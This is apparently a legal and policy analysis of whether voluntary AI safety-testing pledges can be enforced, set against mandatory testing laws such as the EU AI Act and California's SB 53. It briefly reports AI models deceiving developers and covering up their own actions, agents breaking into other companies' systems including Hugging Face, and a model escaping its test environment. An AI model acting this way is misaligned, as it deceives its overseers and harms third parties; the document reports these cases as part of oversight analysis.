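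Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is a fairly strong example of restraint. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic could have sold such a model to many customers. UK AISI later published results that agreed with Anthropic's concerns, but Anthropic had already announced its decision by then.

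OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. Sanger reports that the company ended work on the model after it showed high levels of what OpenAI calls deception, including covering up its own actions. The Seoul commitments call for this kind of decision when a company can't reduce a risk enough. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of its reasons, and the decision came after a summer in which its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Pressure from that episode may have influenced the decision as much as any promise did.

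*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own pauses in testing and releasing models when they called for stricter rules in November 2026. The pauses are a little surprising because both companies had already weakened their written promises to pause. Evidently a company's policy is a poor guide to what it will do under pressure, and companies can be more cautious than their policies require.

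#### When governments want different things

The US government asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, which makes some of the 2026 cases harder to judge. Anthropic's failure to share Mythos 5.1 looks like a step back from its earlier cooperation, but the company may have been doing what the government wanted. In October the government reportedly reversed its request, which The Straits Times described as a softer stance on international safety work. American companies that withhold models from UK AISI now will find it harder to attribute the decision to government pressure.

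#### Tests that come after internal use

A company can also keep a promise to test before release and still test too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Some of the incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

#### Early signs on the White House Accord

OpenAI has started to carry out its newest promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Apollo will examine whether models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning,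 in which a model learns from rewards.

OpenAI says this work supports its commitments under the Accord. So far, it is evidence only of signed agreements, not completed assessments. OpenAI describes it as a first phase, with more "embedded engagements" to follow. It is unclear whether any of the four will serve as the external auditor that each company agreed to hire by 31 December 2026. According to CNA, the board reviews are due a month later, so it is too early to judge whether the six companies are complying.

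### Which promises companies keep

The White House scores partly support the idea that companies are more likely to keep promises that are specific, cheap to carry out and easy for outsiders to see. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related ways of identifying AI content, 64% on public reporting and 35% on red-teaming.

The watermarking score is inflated, though, because companies that don't make audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%, still the highest score for any commitment. But companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and half scored zero. A reward scheme is specific, visible and fairly cheap for a large technology company, so on this theory the score should have been much higher.

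The method also favours visible promises. Wang and colleagues could give points only for what companies had published, so a company that kept its public and private promises equally well would have scored higher on the public ones.

Comparing two visible promises avoids this problem. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Both promises involve publishing information about a model, and the main difference is that a list of capabilities helps to sell it. Commercial interest may explain the scores better than visibility does. It would also explain why so many companies were willing to publish a framework, which takes little effort and reassures customers, while four of the leading developers weakened their promises to pause.

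The evidence is too weak to be confident about any of this. By December 2025, ten of the original 16 Seoul signatories had published a framework, while seven of the 16 White House signatories had public evidence of internal red-teaming by the end of 2024. The difference is only three companies, and the groups and dates are not the same. Which company made a promise may matter more than the type of promise. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the White House commitments, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

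The scores also do not show that the promises changed anything, because a company gets the same credit for something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done about it and whether they would have done it anyway. For access to unreleased models, even a list of the models each government institute received, with the dates of access and release, would help.

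## Whether a voluntary testing promise can be enforced

A public list of the models each institute received would show that a company had skipped a test, but the voluntary agreements provide almost no legal grounds for acting against it. Most possible cases depend on something else the company has done, such as telling customers that a test took place when it didn't.

### An invented case

Larkfield is a hypothetical American AI company that has joined every voluntary agreement. It made the White House commitments of 2023, took part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits, signed an access agreement with CAISI and a memorandum with Britain like Google DeepMind's, joined the framework under Executive Order 14409 and signed the White House Accord. In March 2027 it finishes a new flagship model. Its own staff and an outside firm test the model, but a rival is about to launch, so Larkfield releases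 it without giving any government access to it. In this example, no statute requires government testing.

| Instrument | Who could act | On what ground | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Nobody under the text | None, because Larkfield used outside testers and never promised a government test | None |
| Bletchley statement (2023) | Nobody | None, because the text only recognises that joint testing is important | None beyond public criticism |
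| Seoul commitments (2024) | Nobody under the text | None, if Larkfield assessed the risks itself and explained what part governments played | None beyond public criticism |
| CAISI access agreement | CAISI | Failure to provide a "major new model", if the agreement is binding | Ending the agreement; in theory, damages or a court order |
| British memorandum | British government | Failure to give "priority technical access", which is not a legal duty | A complaint, or an end to cooperation |
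| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Nobody under the order | None, because taking part is voluntary | None under the order, though the government has separate powers such as export controls |
| White House Accord (2026) | Nobody under the text | None, because the Accord calls for an outside auditor, not a government test | None |

The EU's code of practice is missing from the table because the AI Act stands behind it.

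Larkfield has therefore broken at most two promises, and possibly none. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants to strengthen the Accord by having the outside auditors report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders. The agency would then at least learn that Larkfield had skipped the test.

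Larkfield faces more legal risk if it did more than skip a test. Suppose its website claimed that government scientists test every model before release, and it repeated the claim to investors and in a bid for a government contract. Suppose also that a criminal later used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Each of these facts could give someone a case against Larkfield.

### Contract law

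CAISI has the most obvious complaint, because Larkfield made its promise directly to the agency. To win in court, the government would have to prove that both sides intended the agreement to be legally binding, that each gave something in return for the other's promise, and that an official with authority to commit the government approved the deal. It would also have to show that Larkfield broke a term clear enough for a court to apply.

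The exchange is easy to prove, since Larkfield offers access and gets free testing by specialists. An intention to be legally bound is much harder to prove, because the 2024 memoranda were reportedly non-binding and the terms of the 2026 agreements are secret. A judge would also have to decide what counts as a "major new model" and how early Larkfield had to provide it.

Even a binding agreement might not be worth suing over. CAISI's loss would be some wasted staff time, so damages would be small. A court order to hand over the model would be more useful, but only if it came before the launch, and CAISI would first have to find out that Larkfield planned to skip the test.

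The confidentiality terms may be enforceable even if the promise of access is not. Two parties can sign a non-binding statement of cooperation together with a binding duty to keep each other's secrets. If the American agreements work this way, Larkfield could take legal action over a leak, but CAISI would have no legal remedy if Larkfield withheld a model.

A contract claim by Larkfield's customers based on the access agreement would probably fail. American and English courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right. An agreement that the public can't read is unlikely to meet that condition.

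### Misleading consumers

The false claim on Larkfield's website is a better target. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the agency considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, which means that it would probably affect the consumer's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that Larkfield meant to deceive anyone.

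Four days after the first White House pledge, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could enforce it. Senior people from each company had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their own websites. Much of the wording was vague, but the firm considered the promise of internal and external testing specific enough to enforce immediately. The FTC also looks at the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary person, so qualifications in the small print may not protect a company.

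The FTC has taken action over other voluntary promises. In 2014 it settled charges against 14 companies over Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The Kelley Drye article describes such cases as involving false claims of compliance. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over privacy assurances it gave to users of Apple's Safari browser. The article notes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to test the agency's reasoning.

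These precedents fit the website claim well but the skipped test poorly. If Larkfield had never mentioned government testing to its customers, the FTC would have to argue that joining the pledges implied such testing. That argument would be weak, since most of the pledges don't promise a government test. Larkfield could also avoid misleading anyone by announcing on launch day that no government had tested the model, even though it would still have broken its promise to CAISI.

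In a first deception case under section 5, the FTC usually gets an order telling the company to stop, rather than a large fine. It can seek fines if the company later breaks the order. Google's 2012 payment was for breaking an earlier order.

#### Whether the FTC would want to act

The FTC has become more reluctant to bring some kinds of AI cases. In December 2025 it voted 2–0 to set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write product reviews. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency cited the White House's AI Action Plan, and Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* quotes an instruction to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

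However, Rytr is not a close match for Larkfield. The original case rested on what customers might do with the software, and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had objected that this was only a theory. Larkfield would have made the false claim itself. The FTC has also acted on companies' own false claims, such as in its January 2025 order on DoNotPay's advertising of a "robot lawyer", which Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) cites.

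In its proposed 2026 policy statement, the FTC argues that AI companies implicitly tell consumers that their systems aim for the most accurate output possible. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls this "a fairly aggressive theory". If it chose to, the FTC could probably use the same reasoning to find an implied promise of safety testing.

#### Britain and the American states

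Britain's equivalent is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A company breaks it by misleading consumers in a way likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first, a much bigger threat than the FTC's usual first order.

The regulations that the Act replaced dealt directly with companies that broke a voluntary code. A breach could count as misleading if the company had told consumers it was bound by the code and the commitment was firm and verifiable, not just an aspiration. The Bletchley pledge would meet almost none of these conditions. A website claim that "UK AISI tests all our models before release" would come much closer.

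Customers can't sue under section 5 itself, but American states have very similar consumer laws, and many of these laws let both customers and the state attorney general sue.

### Securities law

Larkfield also told investors that governments test its models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Accord, warns that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if a public company's departure from a commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation.

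In a typical fraud case, shareholders would have to prove that:

- Larkfield made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors
- it knew the statement was false, or was reckless about it
- they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares
- they lost money because of it, usually when the truth came out and the price fell

The SEC doesn't need to prove the last two points. But courts often consider statements such as "we are committed to safety" too vague for an investor to rely on, and dismiss cases about them. "CAISI tested our last five models before release" is different because it is either true or false.

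Another problem for the shareholders is that they have lost nothing if skipping the test doesn't lower Larkfield's share price. The price might even rise, because the company launched a month sooner.

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, because it can be liable for a materially false statement in its offering documents even if it didn't know the statement was false. These rules could soon affect the leading developers. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* mentions OpenAI's plan to go public, and NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* refers to a warning in Anthropic's prospectus about "unknown legal risks" from rogue agents. Such warnings reduce a company's exposure to liability. If Larkfield had warned investors that it might release a model without a government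 test, they could hardly claim that it deceived them.

### Negligence

The hospital would sue for negligence. It would need to show that Larkfield owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the damage.

The pledges are most useful for deciding what counts as reasonable care. Arnold & Porter warns that courts may come to see voluntary standards as the industry's prevailing ones, and that insurers may take them into account. Writing about Executive Order 14409, Ropes & Gray argues that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". If all of Larkfield's competitors give CAISI a month with each flagship model, Larkfield will find it hard to argue that a careful company wouldn't do the same.

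The same argument could work against a company that never signed anything. The Accord applies its four layers of control to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". A non-signatory can argue that six competitors have no authority to set its legal duties, but a judge may still treat those competitors' practice as evidence of what is feasible.

A court doesn't have to accept industry practice as the standard of care, whether or not that practice includes outside testing. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs didn't have them. A court could likewise decide that a careful developer would get outside testing even if no other developer did.

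Causation is the bigger obstacle. The hospital would have to show that the government testers would probably have found the dangerous ability, and that Larkfield would then have acted to prevent the attack. But companies have released models after government testers found serious risks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Larkfield could argue that it would have launched anyway, a defence that would be embarrassing but might succeed. It could also blame the criminal, whose choice to attack the hospital came between the release and the damage.

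Plaintiffs have begun to point to companies' own safety standards. The *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in July, describes the OpenAI Foundation as the body that sets OpenAI's safety mission and publishes safety standards for its products. A published standard can help a plaintiff show that the company knew what precautions to take.

David Sacks has argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International. This seriously limits negligence law as a way to enforce testing, because nobody can sue Larkfield for skipping tests unless something goes wrong.

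### Government purchasing

A government agency that buys AI models can require testing in the contract. Larkfield's voluntary promise then becomes a condition of sale, and the agency can withhold payment or cancel the contract if Larkfield doesn't meet it. The agency may also be able to ban the company from future contracts.

In the United States, a false statement about meeting such a condition can be much more expensive. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so a Larkfield employee who knew the test never happened would have a strong reason to report it. This is probably the best of the five legal routes, because it solves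 the problem of secrecy as well as providing a remedy.

But it works only if the condition is in the contract, and the British memoranda don't affect purchasing. Ropes & Gray cites California's new certification system for AI vendors as an example of how a buyer's standards can spread to the wider market, although the system applies only to companies that sell to the state. An agency may also be unwilling to cancel a contract for the best model available. If the agency keeps paying after learning of the skipped test, Larkfield can argue that the test was never material.

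### What regulators and courts have done so far

No court or regulator appears to have penalised an AI company for breaking a voluntary safety pledge. The closest cases concern what companies told consumers, and most are at an early stage.

#### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. NDTV Profit, relaying a Reuters report, adds that Ferguson began it before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so that disclosure can't have prompted the inquiry. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety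 of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC asked each company for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, in a demand more than 50 pages long. Curi's unnamed source also expected the agency to send demands to outside AI organisations and make top executives testify. The FTC plans to examine METR, among other groups.

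The FTC seems to want both the companies' marketing and their safety records, which it would need to check whether they did what they told customers. A deception case about testing would start the same way, but none of these reports mentions promises of government testing. At the start of October, the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

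Ferguson's response is hard to predict. He has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test hack somebody, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. But *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central commentary critical of the Accord, reports that he has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. He might be keen to punish a false claim about safety but much less keen to enforce promises that he thinks protect the companies from competition.

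#### Lawsuits by states and customers

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it wasn't, and quotes as one example OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". The state is asking the court to stop the practices and hold Altman personally liable.

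Eight more states filed separate consumer protection suits against OpenAI on 14 October, seeking financial penalties and changes to its safety practices. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place. OpenAI has defended its safety measures, which include parental controls.

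These suits are mainly about harm to children and other vulnerable users, not about whether a government tested the model. But if Florida wins partly on a statement as general as "core to our mission", other states should find it easier to challenge a specific false claim about testing.

Specific claims are easier to sue over, as a dispute about Anthropic's subscriptions shows. Anthropic advertised its Claude Max plans as providing "5x or 20x more usage" than cheaper plans, and two customers sued, alleging that the weekly limits weren't that much higher. A federal magistrate judge let their claims for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go ahead, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. He hasn't decided whether Anthropic misled anyone. Few of the testing pledges contain anything as easy to check as those usage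 figures.

### The opposite risk: antitrust law

Companies that make safety promises together can also face antitrust claims. Antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can recover three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

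Their main evidence is that on 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies complained of pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. In a post that day, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", but his only specific promise was to accept embedded evaluators. Agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to delay a product. The July statement was a request for governments to support a slowdown, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

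If there was an agreement, safety may not be much of a defence. The complaint argues that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A 1978 Supreme Court decision supports this argument. An association of engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the ban and held that this kind of argument should be made to Congress.

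The case has so far produced only procedural rulings. The judge refused SpaceXAI's request to be separated from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

#### Whether the Accord protects the companies

The signatories of the Accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they have reason to want antitrust protection. They could argue that the president signed the document, and that hiring auditors restricts competition far less than slowing development would. The second argument is fairly strong, because a company with good internal controls can still develop and sell its models as fast as it likes.

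The president's signature gives the companies less protection. The Accord isn't a statute, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, so the companies can't claim that the law forced them to cooperate. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval of oil companies' price-fixing scheme didn't make it legal. Trump's support may make the Justice Department less likely to sue, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Accord also came 17 days after the alleged agreement.

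Amodei seems to have expected the problem, since his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. Companies that share information about cyber threats may already have some protection. Ropes & Gray suggests that a 2015 law could cover the sharing of vulnerabilities under Executive Order 14409, if companies stay within the law's limits. The law wouldn't cover an agreement about when to release a model.

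If Larkfield and its rivals all agreed to hold back their models until each had passed a government test, a customer could argue that they had violated antitrust law by jointly delaying better products. The risk is much lower if each company makes a separate promise to CAISI, because the competitors haven't agreed on anything with each other. A testing period set by Congress would avoid the problem.

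### Why a company might keep its promise anyway

Larkfield may decide to let the government test its model even if nobody can make it. A simple model of that decision is that it tests if

*C* < *B* + *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the delay, *B* is the benefit of the test to Larkfield, *p* is the chance that outsiders find out about a skipped test, and *L* is what Larkfield loses if they do.

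Suppose a month's delay costs $40 million in sales, and the testers find problems worth $15 million to fix early. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of exposure, which would cost Larkfield $80 million in lost customers and trouble with the government. The right-hand side is then $15 million + 0.5 × $80 million = $55 million, which is more than the $40 million in lost sales, so Larkfield tests. These figures are invented, as are the variations in the table, which are in millions of dollars.

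| Situation | Cost of delay | Benefit of test | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Benefit plus expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 15 | 50% | 80 | 55 | Test |
| Access is secret | 40 | 15 | 10% | 80 | 23 | Skip |
| A rival is about to launch | 70 | 15 | 50% | 80 | 55 | Skip |
| Rivals skip their tests too | 40 | 15 | 50% | 40 | 35 | Skip |
| Rival about to launch, plus a fine of 50 | 70 | 15 | 50% | 130 | 80 | Test |

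Secrecy matters so much because it weakens every possible punishment. In the starting case, a loss of just over $50 million is enough to make Larkfield test if the chance of exposure is 50%, but the loss must exceed $250 million if the chance is 10%. A government that can't impose such large penalties could raise the chance of exposure instead.

Competition gives a developer more to lose from delay, and it can also reduce the harm of being caught skipping tests. If every major developer skips its tests, angry customers have no better alternative. But exposure could do Larkfield more harm if a rival advertises its own government tests and picks up the customers Larkfield loses.

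In practice, delay may cost less than in this example. A company can give testers the model while its own staff are still doing the final checks, so the government's test might add only a few days. This could explain why companies have shared so many models voluntarily. Some promises cost even less. AI Central argues that all six signatories already had the controls that the Accord asks for. If so, they will probably keep that promise, but we won't learn much from that about whether they would keep an expensive one.

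Ropes & Gray warns that other parties could subpoena the vulnerability data that companies share under the executive order, and a record of a government test might be just as useful to a plaintiff. If Larkfield's lawyers expect lawsuits, they may prefer to have no written record of what the model can do. Stronger liability could then discourage some of the testing it is supposed to encourage, unless courts also treat the lack of a test as evidence of carelessness.

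## Laws that require testing

A statute can supply what the voluntary agreements lack, which is someone outside the company who can act when it skips a test. But "mandatory testing" can refer to several different things. A law can:

- make a company test its own model
- make it bring in an outside tester
- hold it to the safety framework it has published
- give a government access to the model
- let a government stop a release

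The table places each law on this list. It includes two Californian bills and an American reporting duty that is no longer in force.

| Law | Company must test | Outside tester | Company must follow its own framework | Government access | Government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not in the Act's testing duty | No | Yes, on request | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes | No, but the AI Office receives reports | No, but the company must hold back a model with unacceptable risks |
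| US Executive Order 14110 (until January 2025) | No, but it had to report test results | No | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Indirectly | No, but it must disclose their role | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Indirectly | No, but it must disclose their role | Yes, from 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Indirectly | An outside auditor, from 2028 | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
| California's SB 813 (bill) | No | Optional certification | No | No | No |
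| California's AB 1405 (bill) | No | No, but it sets rules for auditors | No | No | No |
| British law | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these laws requires a company to submit every new model to a government before release. The EU comes closest because it can demand access to a particular model and keep that model off the market.

### The European Union

The AI Act's testing duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

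Article 55 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a company to evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, and to keep a record of the tests. The company must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but there is no recognised standard yet for testing dangerous capabilities. Until the EU publishes one, a company can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies.

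#### The Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the chapter doesn't affect them yet.

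The code is much stricter about outside testing than the Seoul commitments, which only required companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk unless the model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or the signatory can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company with the most capable model on the market would struggle to use the first exception. The second could be easier to overuse, since few organisations can do this work and many are already busy.

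Evaluators also get better access than ordinary customers do. The institute's summary mentions access to the model's chain of thought, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. During drafting, industry representatives objected that such access went far beyond what companies normally gave outsiders.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, describes the use of outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. That is true in practice for companies that rely on the code. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that its own tests are good enough. It would have to persuade the Commission, because non-signatories must show that they comply in another adequate way.

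Signing the code is therefore voluntary, but companies must do the testing whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that breaks the code doesn't automatically commit an offence, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance.

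The code also requires a company to have a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, but the company doesn't have to publish it in full. Mistral could therefore meet this requirement without publishing the framework it promised in Seoul.

#### What the Commission can do

The Commission can first ask a company for documents. If those aren't enough to judge whether the company complies, Article 92 (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026) lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel. The power is therefore better suited to following up a concern than to checking every launch.

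The access can go further than in any published voluntary agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators are asking.

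The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts wouldn't automatically exclude METR or Apollo Research, but they could count against them, even though both gained the relevant experience partly by working with companies such as OpenAI.

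Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after its own evaluation has raised a serious concern. The clause on bringing a company into compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the testing duty. The omission may not matter much, since the Commission can still fine a company for breaking Article 55 and ask it to withdraw the model.

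The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. However, companies don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access to its model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

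#### What it has done so far

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and has used them mainly to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date is probably when the requests were announced, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

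One set of questions covered safety, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

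On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told ECO that both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

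It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable because of this exemption. In a Commission official's view, the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. That reading would cover the Hugging Face attack but still leave most internal testing outside the law.

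No fine, finding of a breach, or evaluation under Article 92 had become public by late November. The AI Office has had its powers for only a short time, though its size may also slow it down. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to accept such evaluators, and the workshop could help make this expected practice under the Act.

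### The United States

#### The reporting duty that disappeared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed the only federal duty on developers that came close to mandatory testing. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, the results of their red-teaming and how they protected the weights, but they didn't have to provide the model.

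President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but hadn't finished it by then. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in state law.

#### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

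The law makes a company's own framework legally binding but doesn't specify any test. If the framework promises a month of testing for biological risks and the company does a week, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The same penalty applies to materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how the company follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

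This is a big change from the Seoul commitments, which provided no remedy when a company ignored its framework. But the law also gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises less has less to breach. Many frameworks were already vague about important actions.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from such use. Officials learn what the company concluded, but they can't run their own tests to check it.

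Employees may be a better check than the attorney general, because an engineer is much more likely to notice that a required test never happened. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting problems.

Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern outside assessors of AI. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would gain some protection against lawsuits in return. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill would itself require developers to submit models for testing.

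The idea behind SB 813 has spread. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal proposal to license "independent verification organizations" that large developers would have to hire for audits. A Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

#### New York and Illinois

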